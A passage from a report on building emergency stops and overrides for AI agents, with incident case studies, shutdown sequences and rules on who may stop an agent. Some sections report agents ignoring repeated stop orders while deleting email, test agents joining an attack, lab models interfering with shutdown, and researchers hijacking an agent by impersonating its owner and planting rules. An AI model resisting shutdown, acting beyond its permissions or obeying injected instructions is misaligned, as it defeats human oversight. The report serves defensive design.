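Meta had also built Belljar, a set of tools that can start containers when no scheduler is working. The engineers worked out which machines had been running the scheduler, installed the right version on one of them, and started a temporary copy with the faulty code disabled. This copy restarted the jobs that the original had stopped. The engineers could then reverse the update in the usual way and remove the temporary copy.

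Most users noticed only a short outage, partly because of Belljar and partly because Meta introduces changes in stages. This change had reached only one data centre, and engineers quickly redirected its users elsewhere. In a talk about what is probably the same incident, Meta dated it to March 2025 and said engineers contained it within minutes. Afterwards Meta moved the store to a scheduler that did not depend on the store. It also made recovery drills mandatory, because engineers seldom need the recovery tools and may use them badly under stress.

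This incident most closely resembles an agent misbehaving. The scheduler had the authority to stop other programs, and it stopped the wrong ones, which disabled the normal means of correcting it. The SOC agent could do something similar by disconnecting the analysts' workstations.

### Comparison by shared dependency

| Incident | What the repair route shared with the failed system | What got engineers past it | Main disruption |
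|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Backbone network and DNS | Engineers inside the data centres | Over 6 hours |
| Rogers, 2022 | Core network, which also carried staff phones | Technicians on site and other operators' SIM cards | About 26 hours |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Status page on the failed infrastructure; one database for all restarting copies in a region | Red-button, then slower restarts | About 3 hours |
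| AWS, 2025 | Internal tools that failed with the database; identical logic in all three Enactors | Temporary repair of the tools, then manual repair of the records | About 14.5 hours |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Power controller, with identical logic in its standby | Switch to a standby electricity supply | About 6 hours |
| Meta near-miss, 2025 (probable date) | Scheduler needed to reverse its own update | Belljar, which works without the scheduler | Short for most users |

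Networks are the most obvious shared part, and they explain the two cases in which engineers had to travel. But a second network would not have repaired AWS's records or started Google's generators, because in those cases the backup had the same logic as the component it backed up. An organisation that checks only its cables and suppliers would miss shared logic.

Facebook and Rogers could fall back on physical access because they owned the equipment. A company that rents its servers and its AI model from others cannot send an analyst to the data centre to unplug the machines, so it has to cut the agent off at a point it controls.

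Reports like these are good evidence of how a repair route fails, because they trace the dependencies one at a time, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails, because successful repairs may go unreported. AWS commits to publishing a summary when a problem has broad and significant effects on customers, and a fault that engineers repair in ten minutes through a backup route may not meet that threshold. The Meta near-miss is public only because its engineers chose to write about a success. If the repair route worked in 95 of 100 serious faults and operators published reports only on the other five, the failure rate in the published reports would be 100%, when the true rate was 5%.

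The length of an outage is also a poor measure of the harm done by a blocked repair route. At AWS, engineers restored the database less than three hours into a disruption that lasted more than 14 hours, and most of the remaining time was spent dealing with the consequences. At Rogers, confusion over which change to reverse added to the delay, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay came from that confusion and how much from the missing access. Rogers is the only one of these cases with an independent review; the other accounts come from the operators themselves, who had some interest in how their failures looked.

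An organisation that wants to know how often its override fails must therefore keep its own count, including drills and small incidents in which everything worked. Meta's monthly exercises produce such a record for its monitoring systems, although a planned exercise is likely to be easier than a real failure at night.

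## Where a running agent can be cut off, and how fast

An organisation needs to know in advance which parts of an agent it can stop from the points it controls, and what each stop leaves running. Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent, and none of them stops everything. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to be stopped, while cases such as deepfakes and biased risk scores mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to act.

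### The six sites

The table follows Perez, except for the last column, which depends on how many customers share each site.

| Site | Usual controller | What a halt stops | What carries on | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New output | Requests the model has already issued | None if the provider blocks one customer; total if it withdraws the model |
| Interfaces to tools | Organisation that deploys the agent | Use of the blocked tool | The program, which may retry, switch tools or take another route | Small, unless other programs use the same interface |
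| The program's server | Deploying organisation or its cloud company | The program | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere | Loss of everything else on that server |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Answers to new requests | The program, with tool calls already issued | Loss of service for every customer on those servers |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computing on those processors | The program, if it runs elsewhere | Loss of service for everyone who shares them |
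| The power supply | Utility or data centre | All equipment on the supply | Effects and tasks in other systems | Loss of every machine on the supply |

The program and the model usually run on servers that belong to different firms, and stopping one does not stop the other. Suppose the provider stops the model while the SOC agent is disconnecting computers. The program gets no new output, but a connector that has already received forty disconnection commands can still carry them out. If the company shuts down the program's server instead, the model remains available to any other copy of the program. Cloud platforms often restart a stopped program automatically, so the agent may be running again within a minute unless someone has turned that feature off.

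A halt by the model provider can cut off users it was not aimed at. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July. A company whose agents ran on those models needed its manual fallback even though its agents had not misbehaved.

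It is not yet practical to stop an agent in an emergency through the processors it runs on. Export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips but do not cover what happens once the chips are running. Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation.

Perez treats the list of six as incomplete and counts the channel between agents as a further site. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages through a shared software repository, although they were supposed to work in isolation, and 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. An organisation that runs several agents should therefore know which shared folders, queues and message boards those agents can all write to.

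Most organisations directly control only the interfaces to tools, the server that runs their program, and the key the program uses to call the model. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines also controls the model's servers.

### What every halt leaves behind

Halting an agent does not undo its effects on other systems. Once the SOC agent's command reaches the firewall, the rule that keeps the payroll server offline stays in place even if the agent is deleted. The same is true of a changed database record or an order placed with a supplier. People have to reverse these effects separately, so they need a list of what the agent changed.

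Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't stop tasks it has already handed to other programs, such as schedulers and mail servers, which carry them out later under their own accounts. The SOC agent might schedule a job for 3:00 a.m. that disconnects every computer with an outdated browser. If the analysts revoke the agent's credentials at 2:30, the scheduler still runs the job at 3:00. A sub-agent with its own account can likewise keep running after the agent that created it has stopped.

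Someone has to cancel each pending task where it is waiting, and this should happen before most repairs. A pending task can cause new damage during the repairs, while a completed change is often no worse an hour later.

### Revoking credentials

Revoking a credential takes effect at the service that checks it, so it works wherever the program is running, including in copies nobody knew about. Its speed depends on how the service checks credentials.

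Some services look up a key in a central list at every request, so deleting the key stops the agent as soon as the change has reached every copy of the list. Many other services accept access tokens. The sign-in service issues a signed token with an expiry time, and other services accept it until then without checking with the sign-in service again. This avoids many lookups and keeps people working through a short outage of the sign-in service. But it also means that disabling the agent's account only prevents the agent from getting a new token, and its current token still works until it expires.

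Such tokens commonly last an hour, though settings vary and some services can reject a token early if the sign-in service notifies them. For each service its agent uses, an organisation can read the token lifetime in the settings, but it should measure how long a revocation takes to work. The trade publication TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that time the response and confirm that the credentials no longer work.

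Revocation is also harder when several programs share an account. If the SOC agent uses the same account as the nightly backup, revoking it stops the backup too, and an analyst who knows this may hesitate. An agent should have its own accounts, and the runbook should list them all. The runbook may also need to cover more than accounts. For a coding agent caught up in a malware attack, TechTarget suggests replacing the secrets it could read and marking its stored context as invalid. Otherwise the agent could restart with the attacker's instructions still in its memory.

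### Blocking at a gateway and cutting the network

A gateway is a program that the agent's requests must pass through to reach the model, tools or both. A single rule at the gateway can block the agent even while its access tokens are still valid.

MuleSoft, a software company that sells such a gateway, lets operators block one request, one session, one agent or everything belonging to a customer. On most platforms, according to MuleSoft, the only alternative is to tear down the environment in which the agent runs, which takes several minutes and also takes every healthy agent there offline. The argument for a narrow block applies to any vendor's gateway. Large organisations run many copies of a gateway, and an agent may get through on a retry unless the block reaches all of them. MuleSoft's product is meant to block an agent at every copy simultaneously.

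A gateway controls only what passes through it. If it sits between the program and the model, blocking traffic there stops new output but not a script that the program has already started. If it sits in front of the tools, the program may still be able to reach some of them directly. The usual fix is to configure the network so that the program's server can reach only the gateway.

Cutting the server's network access is cruder, but it stops every remote action, including those through routes nobody knew about. Unlike a power cut, it leaves the machine running with its memory and logs intact. But the program can still damage files on its own disk, and some firewalls check only new connections, so open ones may survive the block. Investigators also need a way in that the block doesn't close. The SOC's analysts already have a tool for isolating infected computers, and they can use it on the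 agent's server, provided the agent's account cannot undo the isolation.

### Leases

Revocation, gateway blocks and network cuts all require a command to arrive. A lease expires without one, so it works even when people have lost every route to the agent or nobody is awake.

The check on the lease has to run outside the agent, in the gateway or the receiving service. If the agent's own program measures the ten minutes, a fault in that program can disable the lease too. Renewal should also depend on something that would be missing if the agent went wrong, such as an analyst's confirmation or a passing result from a test that separate software runs on the agent's recent actions. A timer that renews the lease automatically will also renew it for a misbehaving agent.

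A longer lease lets the agent tolerate longer faults in the renewal service, but it also delays a shutdown. If the SOC's renewal service issues a fresh ten-minute lease every minute, the agent can work through a nine-minute fault in that service. But analysts who withhold renewal to stop the agent must also wait at least nine minutes. A two-minute lease would shorten the wait but leave the agent able to tolerate only a one-minute fault. A lease is therefore better as a backstop than as the first method for stopping an agent.

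### How many changes get through

The damage from a runaway agent depends on how fast it acts and on how long people take to stop it. If it makes *r* changes a second, people need *d* seconds to notice and decide, and the stop needs *e* seconds to take effect, then:

changes made = *r* × (*d* + *e*)

Suppose an agent makes two changes a second to customer records, and people need five minutes to notice a problem and decide to stop it. By then the agent has made 600 changes. How many more it makes depends on the route they choose to stop it.

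| Stop | Time to take effect | Further changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway block | 10 seconds | 20 | 620 |
| Withholding renewal of a ten-minute lease | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 1,200 | Up to 1,800 |
| Disabling the account while a token has 60 minutes left | 60 minutes | 7,200 | 7,800 |

If each change takes 30 seconds to reverse, reversing 620 changes takes about five hours and reversing 7,800 takes 65. The person who disabled the account may also believe the agent has stopped and move on to other work, because the sign-in service will show the account as disabled throughout that hour.

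With the gateway block, almost all the damage happens before the decision to block. Noticing the problem a minute sooner would prevent 120 changes, while making the block take effect in one second would prevent only 18. With the 60-minute token, faster detection hardly helps until the organisation can cut the agent off faster. An organisation can use both routes together, with the gateway block limiting the damage until revocation takes effect and covers any path that avoids the gateway.

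Some agents work far faster than this one. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report, describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or about 480 a second. If a team had needed five minutes to notice, the deletion would already have finished, and no method of stopping the agent would have saved any files.

For agents this fast, people have to limit *r* beforehand. A cap of one change every ten seconds would reduce the 600 changes in the first example to 30. A lease can also expire after every 100 changes, rather than after a set time, so that the agent has to wait for renewal before making more. Both measures slow the agent down even when it is working properly, which is acceptable for deleting records but much less so for reading them.

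Automatic detection can shorten *d*. Perez cites a study of agents that drift into violations one step at a time. A monitor caught about 95% of the violations and gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning. At two steps a second, that is less than two seconds, which is too short for an analyst to use. But a gateway could pause the agent automatically and let the analyst decide whether it should resume.

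### Why a typed stop message is not an override

An agent that takes instructions by chat can fail to stop when told to, even though telling it is the most natural way to stop it. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

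Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the program condenses the earlier part of a long session because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

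At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times, the last in capitals, but it kept issuing commands to delete her email. She ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed all the processes on it. Ahmed reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

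All the accounts are based on Yue's own posts, but they differ on the damage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete her emails, while Windows Central reports that a large part of the inbox was gone. The accounts agree that the stop failed, and the screenshot shows this minute by minute.

Yue's orders travelled through the same chat and program as the agent's ordinary work, and if they reached the model at all, they did so as more text to take into account. Even an obedient model might not have been able to stop the deletions. One of the agent's commands carried a comment about looping until everything old was gone, and such a loop can keep deleting without further output from the model. Killing the processes stopped both the agent and any such loop. The original safeguard had the same weakness as the stop messages, since "ask me first" was only a sentence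 in the session. If the agent's credential had allowed it to read email but not delete it, compaction could not have removed that limit.

OpenClaw's next release extended the list of phrases that stop the agent when sent as a complete message, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). "Stop openclaw" now works with any number of exclamation marks, and so does "do not do that", which Yue had also typed. Conventional software matches these phrases, so the stop no longer depends on the model's interpretation. This is a better way to stop the agent, but it is still in-band because it needs the chat service and the agent's program to be working. A frightened user may also type a sentence that isn't on the list.

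*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KillBench, a set of tests that measures how often text alone halts an agent. The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal details from a site, and placed a stop text on the second page each agent visited. They tried four kinds of text on five models and counted how often agents that reached the text halted at once, before doing any harm.

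The best stop text, produced by an automated search, worked in 47.1% of cases on average. A handwritten command to stop worked in 46.3%, a legal warning in 22.6%, and a string of characters optimised against a different model in 3.7%. Average rates by model ranged from 8.9% for Gemma 4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. The most effective combination of model and text reached 98%. But when the agent was instructed to ignore such texts in its standing instructions, the best one worked only 16.4% of the time.

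The texts also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed about 79% of a set of harmless tasks with no stop text, 22% with the best text on the page, and less than 1% with the handwritten command.

KillBench's stop texts come from a website, while Yue's came from the agent's own user. A model may give more weight to its user's messages, so the percentages don't carry over directly. In other respects the tests make the stop texts look more effective than they would be in practice, since every agent that got far enough was sure to read one. The researchers also ran each combination only once. Still, an override that failed 53% of the time would miss about two of the four dangerous failures a year in the earlier example, even if it shared nothing with the agent.

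Models in laboratory tests have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. The KillBench results contradict TechTarget's claim that an agent will ignore a stop command whenever it can, but nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular agent will obey.

Sometimes an agent obeys too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A stop message that works for anyone who can write to the agent lets an attacker easily disable it. People should type "stop" if that is quickest, but they should also go straight to another control.

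### When the control link fails

Designers of an override also have to choose what the agent does when it loses its connection to the stop control. TechTarget recommends that it switch to a locked or limited mode. Perez notes that process plants often work in a similar way, moving towards a safe state without a command when they lose power or signal.

Failing closed creates manual work, and a rough calculation can make that work seem too much to accept. Suppose the SOC's control link fails once a month for 20 minutes, or four hours a year. During those four hours, an agent that fails closed leaves the analysts to do its work by hand, while one that fails open keeps working without a stop control. If the agent has four dangerous failures a year at random moments, one would begin during a link failure about once in 550 years. On these figures, failing open seems better.

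The weak point is the assumption that the link fails at random, because the SOC agent, or an attacker who has taken it over, can break the link. If one dangerous failure in ten also cuts the link, a fail-open agent keeps running without a stop control about once every two and a half years.

Attackers can exploit a fail-closed agent too. An intruder who cuts the control link switches off the company's automatic defence and may then move between computers more freely. The analysts can reduce this risk by setting a separate rule for each of the agent's permissions. When the link is lost, the agent loses its permission to disconnect computers but continues to read and sort alerts, and an alarm prompts the analysts to disconnect computers themselves.

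Some work is dangerous to stop. If an agent that adjusts the cooling in a data centre loses contact, it should not leave the fans off. Its permission should end, so that it fails closed, and a simple thermostat set to a fixed temperature should take over the cooling.

### Partial and full stops

A full stop halts the whole agent, while a partial stop removes some of its powers or suspends some of its tasks. TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop, which immediately ends connections and revokes keys, from a quarantine, which suspends one session or queue so that people can resume it after fixing the fault.

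Partial stops leave less work for people to take over. If the SOC agent loses only its power to disconnect computers, it can keep sorting alerts while analysts handle the disconnections. Partial stops are also easier to order when operators only suspect a problem. MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate when the signs are ambiguous, and that being able to reverse a stop in seconds makes it reasonable to act early. That argument is persuasive, but MuleSoft's restore function returns the agent to its state before the freeze. If that state included a planted instruction or a mistaken plan, the agent resumes with it.

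A partial stop is risky because people may disable the wrong part. An agent that has lost one tool may reach the same result with another, and an agent under an attacker's control may give misleading answers even when it can no longer act. When the cause is unknown, a sensible first step is to restrict the agent to read-only access. If there are signs of an attacker, a full stop is safer because the agent could pass on what it reads.

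### Knight Capital's improvised stop

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order-routing software for about 45 minutes. The software was conventional, but the firm faced the same choice between stopping a system and trying to repair it while it ran. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened.

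The software split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to the markets. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. According to the SEC order quoted in Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. The SEC said the function was also defective, because Knight had moved part of its code in 2005 and the function no longer registered how many shares it had already traded. The eighth server sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received.

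Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so its staff looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then triggered the old function on those servers too.

By the end, Knight had sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, according to SEC figures that Courthouse News reported. It had traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. After the orders stopped, the firm still held several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

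Returning to an earlier version is a repair that works only if people have correctly identified what changed and what the earlier version will do. Cutting the router off from the markets would have needed no diagnosis and would have held up only 212 legitimate customer orders. Teams that run AI agents face the same temptation to roll back first, because restoring yesterday's instructions or the previous model is quick and seems to stop the agent. They should cut the agent off first and restore the earlier version while the agent cannot act.

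### The order of a safe shutdown

Machinery standards distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the power goes off only at the end. Perez argues that an agent needs a controlled stop where possible, because a clean stop has to deal in turn with the tasks the agent has scheduled and the instructions it has sent. The six sites do not form a shutdown sequence. Whether the agent ends in a safe state depends on which sites people halt and what they preserve along the way.

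For the SOC agent, the sequence might be:

1. Block its power to change anything, at the gateway or at the firewall service that receives its commands. This comes first because every later step takes time.
2. Switch off whatever could restart it or give it new work, including automatic restarts, schedules and incoming alerts. Send the alerts to the analysts instead.
3. Freeze its queues, and cancel tasks that it has passed to other programs. Keep a copy of each queue, because it shows what the agent was about to do.
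4. Give half-finished operations a short deadline, perhaps 30 seconds, to finish or reverse. A firewall update that stops halfway may leave the network in a condition that nobody planned.
5. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and the list of computers it has disconnected to a place its credentials cannot reach.
6. Stop the program and its sub-agents, and revoke all their credentials, including the key for the model.
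7. Check the firewall itself for new disconnections until the last token has expired. The agent's control panel may show "stopped" while a forgotten copy is still at work.

The analysts can then reconnect the computers that the agent disconnected by mistake. If they did this before step 3, a queued command might undo their work.

The sequence takes several minutes, and the first step has to hold throughout. If the block fails, or if the agent is causing irreversible harm, the analysts should go straight to cutting its network access or stopping its server, even though this may lose logs and leave operations half done. The runbook should state which kinds of harm justify this, so that analysts don't have to decide during an incident.

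## Who can use the override, and when

The shutdown sequence works only if the analyst at the keyboard can sign in, has permission to stop the agent and is willing to do it. Any of these conditions may not be met overnight.

### How to build an emergency account

Microsoft publishes guidance on emergency accounts for Entra ID, the service through which many companies manage sign-in to their cloud systems. It is for administrators who have locked themselves out, for instance because a mobile network failure keeps confirmation codes from reaching their phones. Most of the steps also suit an agent's override:

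1. Create at least two accounts. They should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, with no link to the company's own sign-in servers, so that a fault in those servers cannot disable them.
2. Give each account the highest administrative role, permanently. Administrators often have to activate such a role when they need it, sometimes with a colleague's approval. Microsoft describes how this can lock everyone out: nobody can approve an activation because nobody has an active role.
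3. Use a different sign-in method from the administrators' usual one. If they normally confirm their identity in a phone app, the emergency accounts should use a hardware key, a small device that plugs into a computer.
4. Exempt the accounts from the automatic rules that block sign-ins, such as those from unapproved devices. Make sure, too, that no clean-up program deletes the accounts' credentials because nobody has used them.
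5. Store the keys in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorised people can get at them. Set aside a secure computer for using them.
6. Send an alert to other administrators at every sign-in. Afterwards, a review should establish whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and what the person did with the account.
7. Test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change. The tester should sign in, carry out an administrative task, check that the alert arrives and update the list of authorised people. Somebody should also change the safe's combination when a person who knew it leaves.
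8. Renew the credentials. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a training workshop, recommends doing so every 90 days or immediately after staff changes.

Microsoft does not ask for new credentials after each use, but an organisation should consider it, because several people may handle the key and learn its PIN in an emergency. This would mean changing the PIN, returning the key to a sealed envelope, and registering a new key if the old one was ever out of sight. The advice that credentials should never expire still holds, because a credential that expires automatically may do so unnoticed, whereas a person who replaces one can test the new one first.

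Both accounts still work if the company's own sign-in service fails, but not if Microsoft's Entra ID fails. Microsoft advises companies to keep separate emergency access for equipment on their own premises, with neither route depending on the other. The SOC would therefore also want a local account on the gateway or firewall it uses to block the agent.

A shared account makes it harder to hold people accountable, because the log records the account but not the person who used it. A signed register at the safe helps. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which identify the user and can be used from home, but each needs its own key, storage and tests.

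Hospitals face a looser requirement because HIPAA, the US health-privacy law behind the emergency access procedure mentioned earlier, lets them choose the method. A hospital could meet the requirement with Microsoft's accounts or with a warning screen like the one in Porto, where doctors sign in under their own names. The HIPAA procedure covers access to information, but an agent's override also has to change something, so a hospital that can open every record in an emergency may still be unable to stop an agent that edits them.

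### Easy to reach, hard to misuse

Many of these steps involve a tradeoff between security and access. Exempting an account from the automatic sign-in rules helps an analyst sign in during an outage, but it also helps a thief who has the key. Storing the key in a safe makes it harder to steal, but an analyst working from home can't get to it.

Washington's transit authority faced a similar choice about the stop buttons on its escalators. Perez recounts that it did not publicise the buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Hiding a control is poor security because it hinders rescuers, who have no time to search for it, more than it hinders pranksters.

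For an agent, the organisation can ease the conflict by separating the power to stop it from every other power. Someone who steals a key to Microsoft's highest role can take over the whole company's accounts. If a key could only tell the SOC's gateway to block this agent, a thief could use it to force the analysts into a few hours of manual work. An intruder might want that, so each use should set off an alarm. But the damage is limited enough for every analyst on duty to carry a stop-only key, while the keys to the full emergency accounts stay in the safe.

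### Why the agent should not check who is giving the order

A stop command that anyone can issue is only as safe as the check on who issued it, and agents are bad at making that check. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Yue's emails. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord.

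One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for private information about other people. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". This failed in the same channel because Discord gives each user a permanent ID, and Ash detected the mismatch. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the researcher as its owner.

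Perez's example of an agent that obeys too readily is Ash, which deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character on a stranger's orders. It is less certain that Ash carried out the shutdown. It complied according to the paper's summary of the case, but according to a caption it only began to prepare one.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but they note that this fix is specific to one platform. The agent also still has to check the ID itself. OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, so a stranger who talks an agent into one edit could replace the ID.

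Another researcher, without impersonating anyone, eventually got Ash to agree to leave the server. Ash had published the names of six researchers, including this one, without their consent, and the researcher rejected each remedy it offered as insufficient. Ash also refused to respond to users who had no part in the dispute, and it stayed on the server only because its real owner stepped in.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which Ash should get other agents to shut down, and Ash tried to. A check on stop commands therefore has to distinguish people from programs, as well as owners from strangers.

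The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it shows that such attacks can work but not how often they do. Some other attempts at manipulation failed. But one successful attack is enough to rule out relying on the agent's judgement for an override.

The check belongs in conventional software such as the gateway, and a hardware key makes it simple:

1. The analyst plugs in the key and asks the gateway to block the agent.
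2. The gateway sends the key a random number.
3. The analyst touches the key, which signs the number with a secret that never leaves the device.
4. The gateway compares the signature with its list of authorised keys and, if it matches one, applies the block.

The agent has no part in this exchange. Neither a stranger who knows the owner's name nor an agent that has read every message in the company can produce the signature. The key works only when someone touches it, so another program cannot use a key that has been left plugged in. The list of authorised keys has to be stored where the agent's credentials don't allow it to make changes.

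### Equipment that anyone can stop

Authentication can also keep out the person who most needs the control. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child can see the danger but has no permission to intervene, and the oven has no mechanical stop.

The machinery standard ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to start with a single human action and to override all other functions. A control that requires a password first would not comply. Where an agent runs physical equipment, such as an oven or a conveyor belt, people nearby should have a button or valve that needs no credentials and cuts the power or gas without going through the agent's program. The agent may keep sending commands, so the equipment should stay off until somebody resets it by hand.

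Besides the risk of injury from an abrupt stop, open access can make it impossible to find out who pressed the button. London's railway byelaws deal with misuse afterwards, by fining people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Fines would not be enough at a refinery, where a sudden halt is itself dangerous, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown there to qualified operators. A control that requires no credentials suits equipment that is nearly always safer off than on.

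If the SOC runs its agent on its own server, the closest equivalent is the server's network cable. Anyone in the room can pull it out, so the lock on the door, rather than a credential, limits who can use the override.

### Stops that people did not use

Everyone on the escalator at Davis station, near Boston, had the authority to stop it with a marked button. *Escalator accident*, by Braddish, quotes the transit authority's statement that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of the escalator, and the machinery caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his neck. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, according to Perez. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.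 McCluskey died ten days later.

The authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator trapped a second rider, but this time the person just ahead stopped it within about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury (WHDH, 2026). In June, passers-by had also stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by their clothing, and the person was unhurt (City of Cambridge, *Escalator Safety*, 2026). The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of McCluskey's death, and two rescues are too few to separate their effects.

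A reminder can help people who don't know about a button or don't think of it. Airline pilots know how to break off a landing and have the authority to do it. Airline policies require a *go-around*, in which the pilots stop descending, climb away and try again, if an approach is *unstable*. This means that, below a set height, the aircraft is outside limits such as those for speed and rate of descent.

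Pilots rarely break off unstable approaches, even though policy requires it. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, then, about 400 are unstable, and pilots break off about 12 of those and continue the other 388.

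*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) used worldwide surveys of pilots and airline managers to find out why. Pilots had little awareness of the risks of landing from an unstable approach and thought the criteria for going around were unrealistic. Crews communicated poorly about the decision. Managers paid little attention to breaches of the policy, which the industry had come to accept as normal.

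The pilots' criticism of the criteria was partly justified. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the Foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk. Go-arounds also have their own dangers, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The report's headline estimate, that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, is stated too confidently, because it takes a result about aircraft that left the runway and applies it to every kind of approach and landing accident.

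Stopping an AI agent is usually less dangerous than a go-around. But the analyst, like the pilot, sees most suspicious moments pass without harm, and each of these makes the next one easier to ignore.

### Triggers, authority and protection

How sure should an analyst be before stopping the agent? Let *q* be the chance that it is really misbehaving, *L* the loss if it is and nobody stops it, and *S* the cost of stopping it, which the company pays whether or not the stop was necessary. Stopping is worthwhile when:

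*q* × *L* > *S*, or *q* > *S* / *L*

If a stop costs $2,000 in manual work and an unstopped failure costs $100,000, the analyst should stop the agent whenever the chance of misbehaviour is above 2%. Most stops at that threshold would be unnecessary, but the policy would still save the company money overall.

The analyst's own threshold may be different. Suppose a needless stop causes the analyst twice as much trouble as a failure to stop, because colleagues who also missed the failure share the blame. An analyst who considered only that trouble would act when *q* was greater than 2 × (1 − *q*), or above 67%. Between 2% and 67%, the company needs a stop but the analyst has a personal reason to wait. The figures are invented, but any organisation that questions people only about the stops they make will create a similar gap.

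Setting triggers in advance narrows the gap, because the analyst no longer has to estimate *q* during an incident. The SOC might decide that analysts will block the agent if it disconnects any server on a protected list, or if they have to reverse two of its disconnections within an hour. The runbook should give the exact numbers. The SOC should test the triggers on past records before using them, since analysts will soon ignore one that fires every night for no reason, just as pilots ignored limits they thought unrealistic.

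Blajev and Curtis suggest that automated alerts could be the most effective way to improve go-around decisions. An alert for the SOC should include both the problem and the action to take, such as "The agent has disconnected a protected server. Block it now."

Analysts need permission to stop an agent on their own judgement, as well as when a trigger is met. In the 16 years of runway accidents that the Foundation examined, just over half followed a fully stable approach, with problems starting only during the landing. An agent can likewise pass every check and then do something that no trigger covers.

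That permission has to belong to the person on duty. If the agent from the earlier example makes two changes a second, waiting 20 minutes for a manager to answer the phone allows another 2,400 changes. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California divided this authority between the people who see a hazard and those trained to deal with it. As Perez explains, any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. For the SOC, the division might look like this:

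| Action | Who may take it | Check on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a stop | Any employee | None |
| Block the agent's power to change anything | Any analyst on duty | Own stop-only key |
| Use a full emergency account | Senior analyst on duty | Key from the safe, with an alert to other administrators |
| Restart the agent | Two people, one of whom was not involved in the stop | Normal sign-in |

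Restarting the system should require two people and stopping it only one, because a mistaken stop causes a few hours of manual work, while a mistaken restart may repeat the harm. Requiring two people to stop it would protect against misuse, but an analyst working a night shift alone could not use the override.

People who stop the agent in good faith also need protection from blame. The company could adapt the reasonable cause test in London's byelaw by promising not to discipline an analyst who acted on a trigger or can describe what looked wrong. The promise should be in writing, and managers will have to keep it even when a stop proves expensive and unnecessary.

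Organisations should review both each use of the override and each time the agent met a trigger and nobody stopped it. Microsoft's guidance calls for a review each time someone uses an emergency account, but reviewing only those uses would miss the cases where an analyst waited. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up, without punishment, each time pilots continue an unstable approach to an unstable landing.

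### What the rate of use reveals

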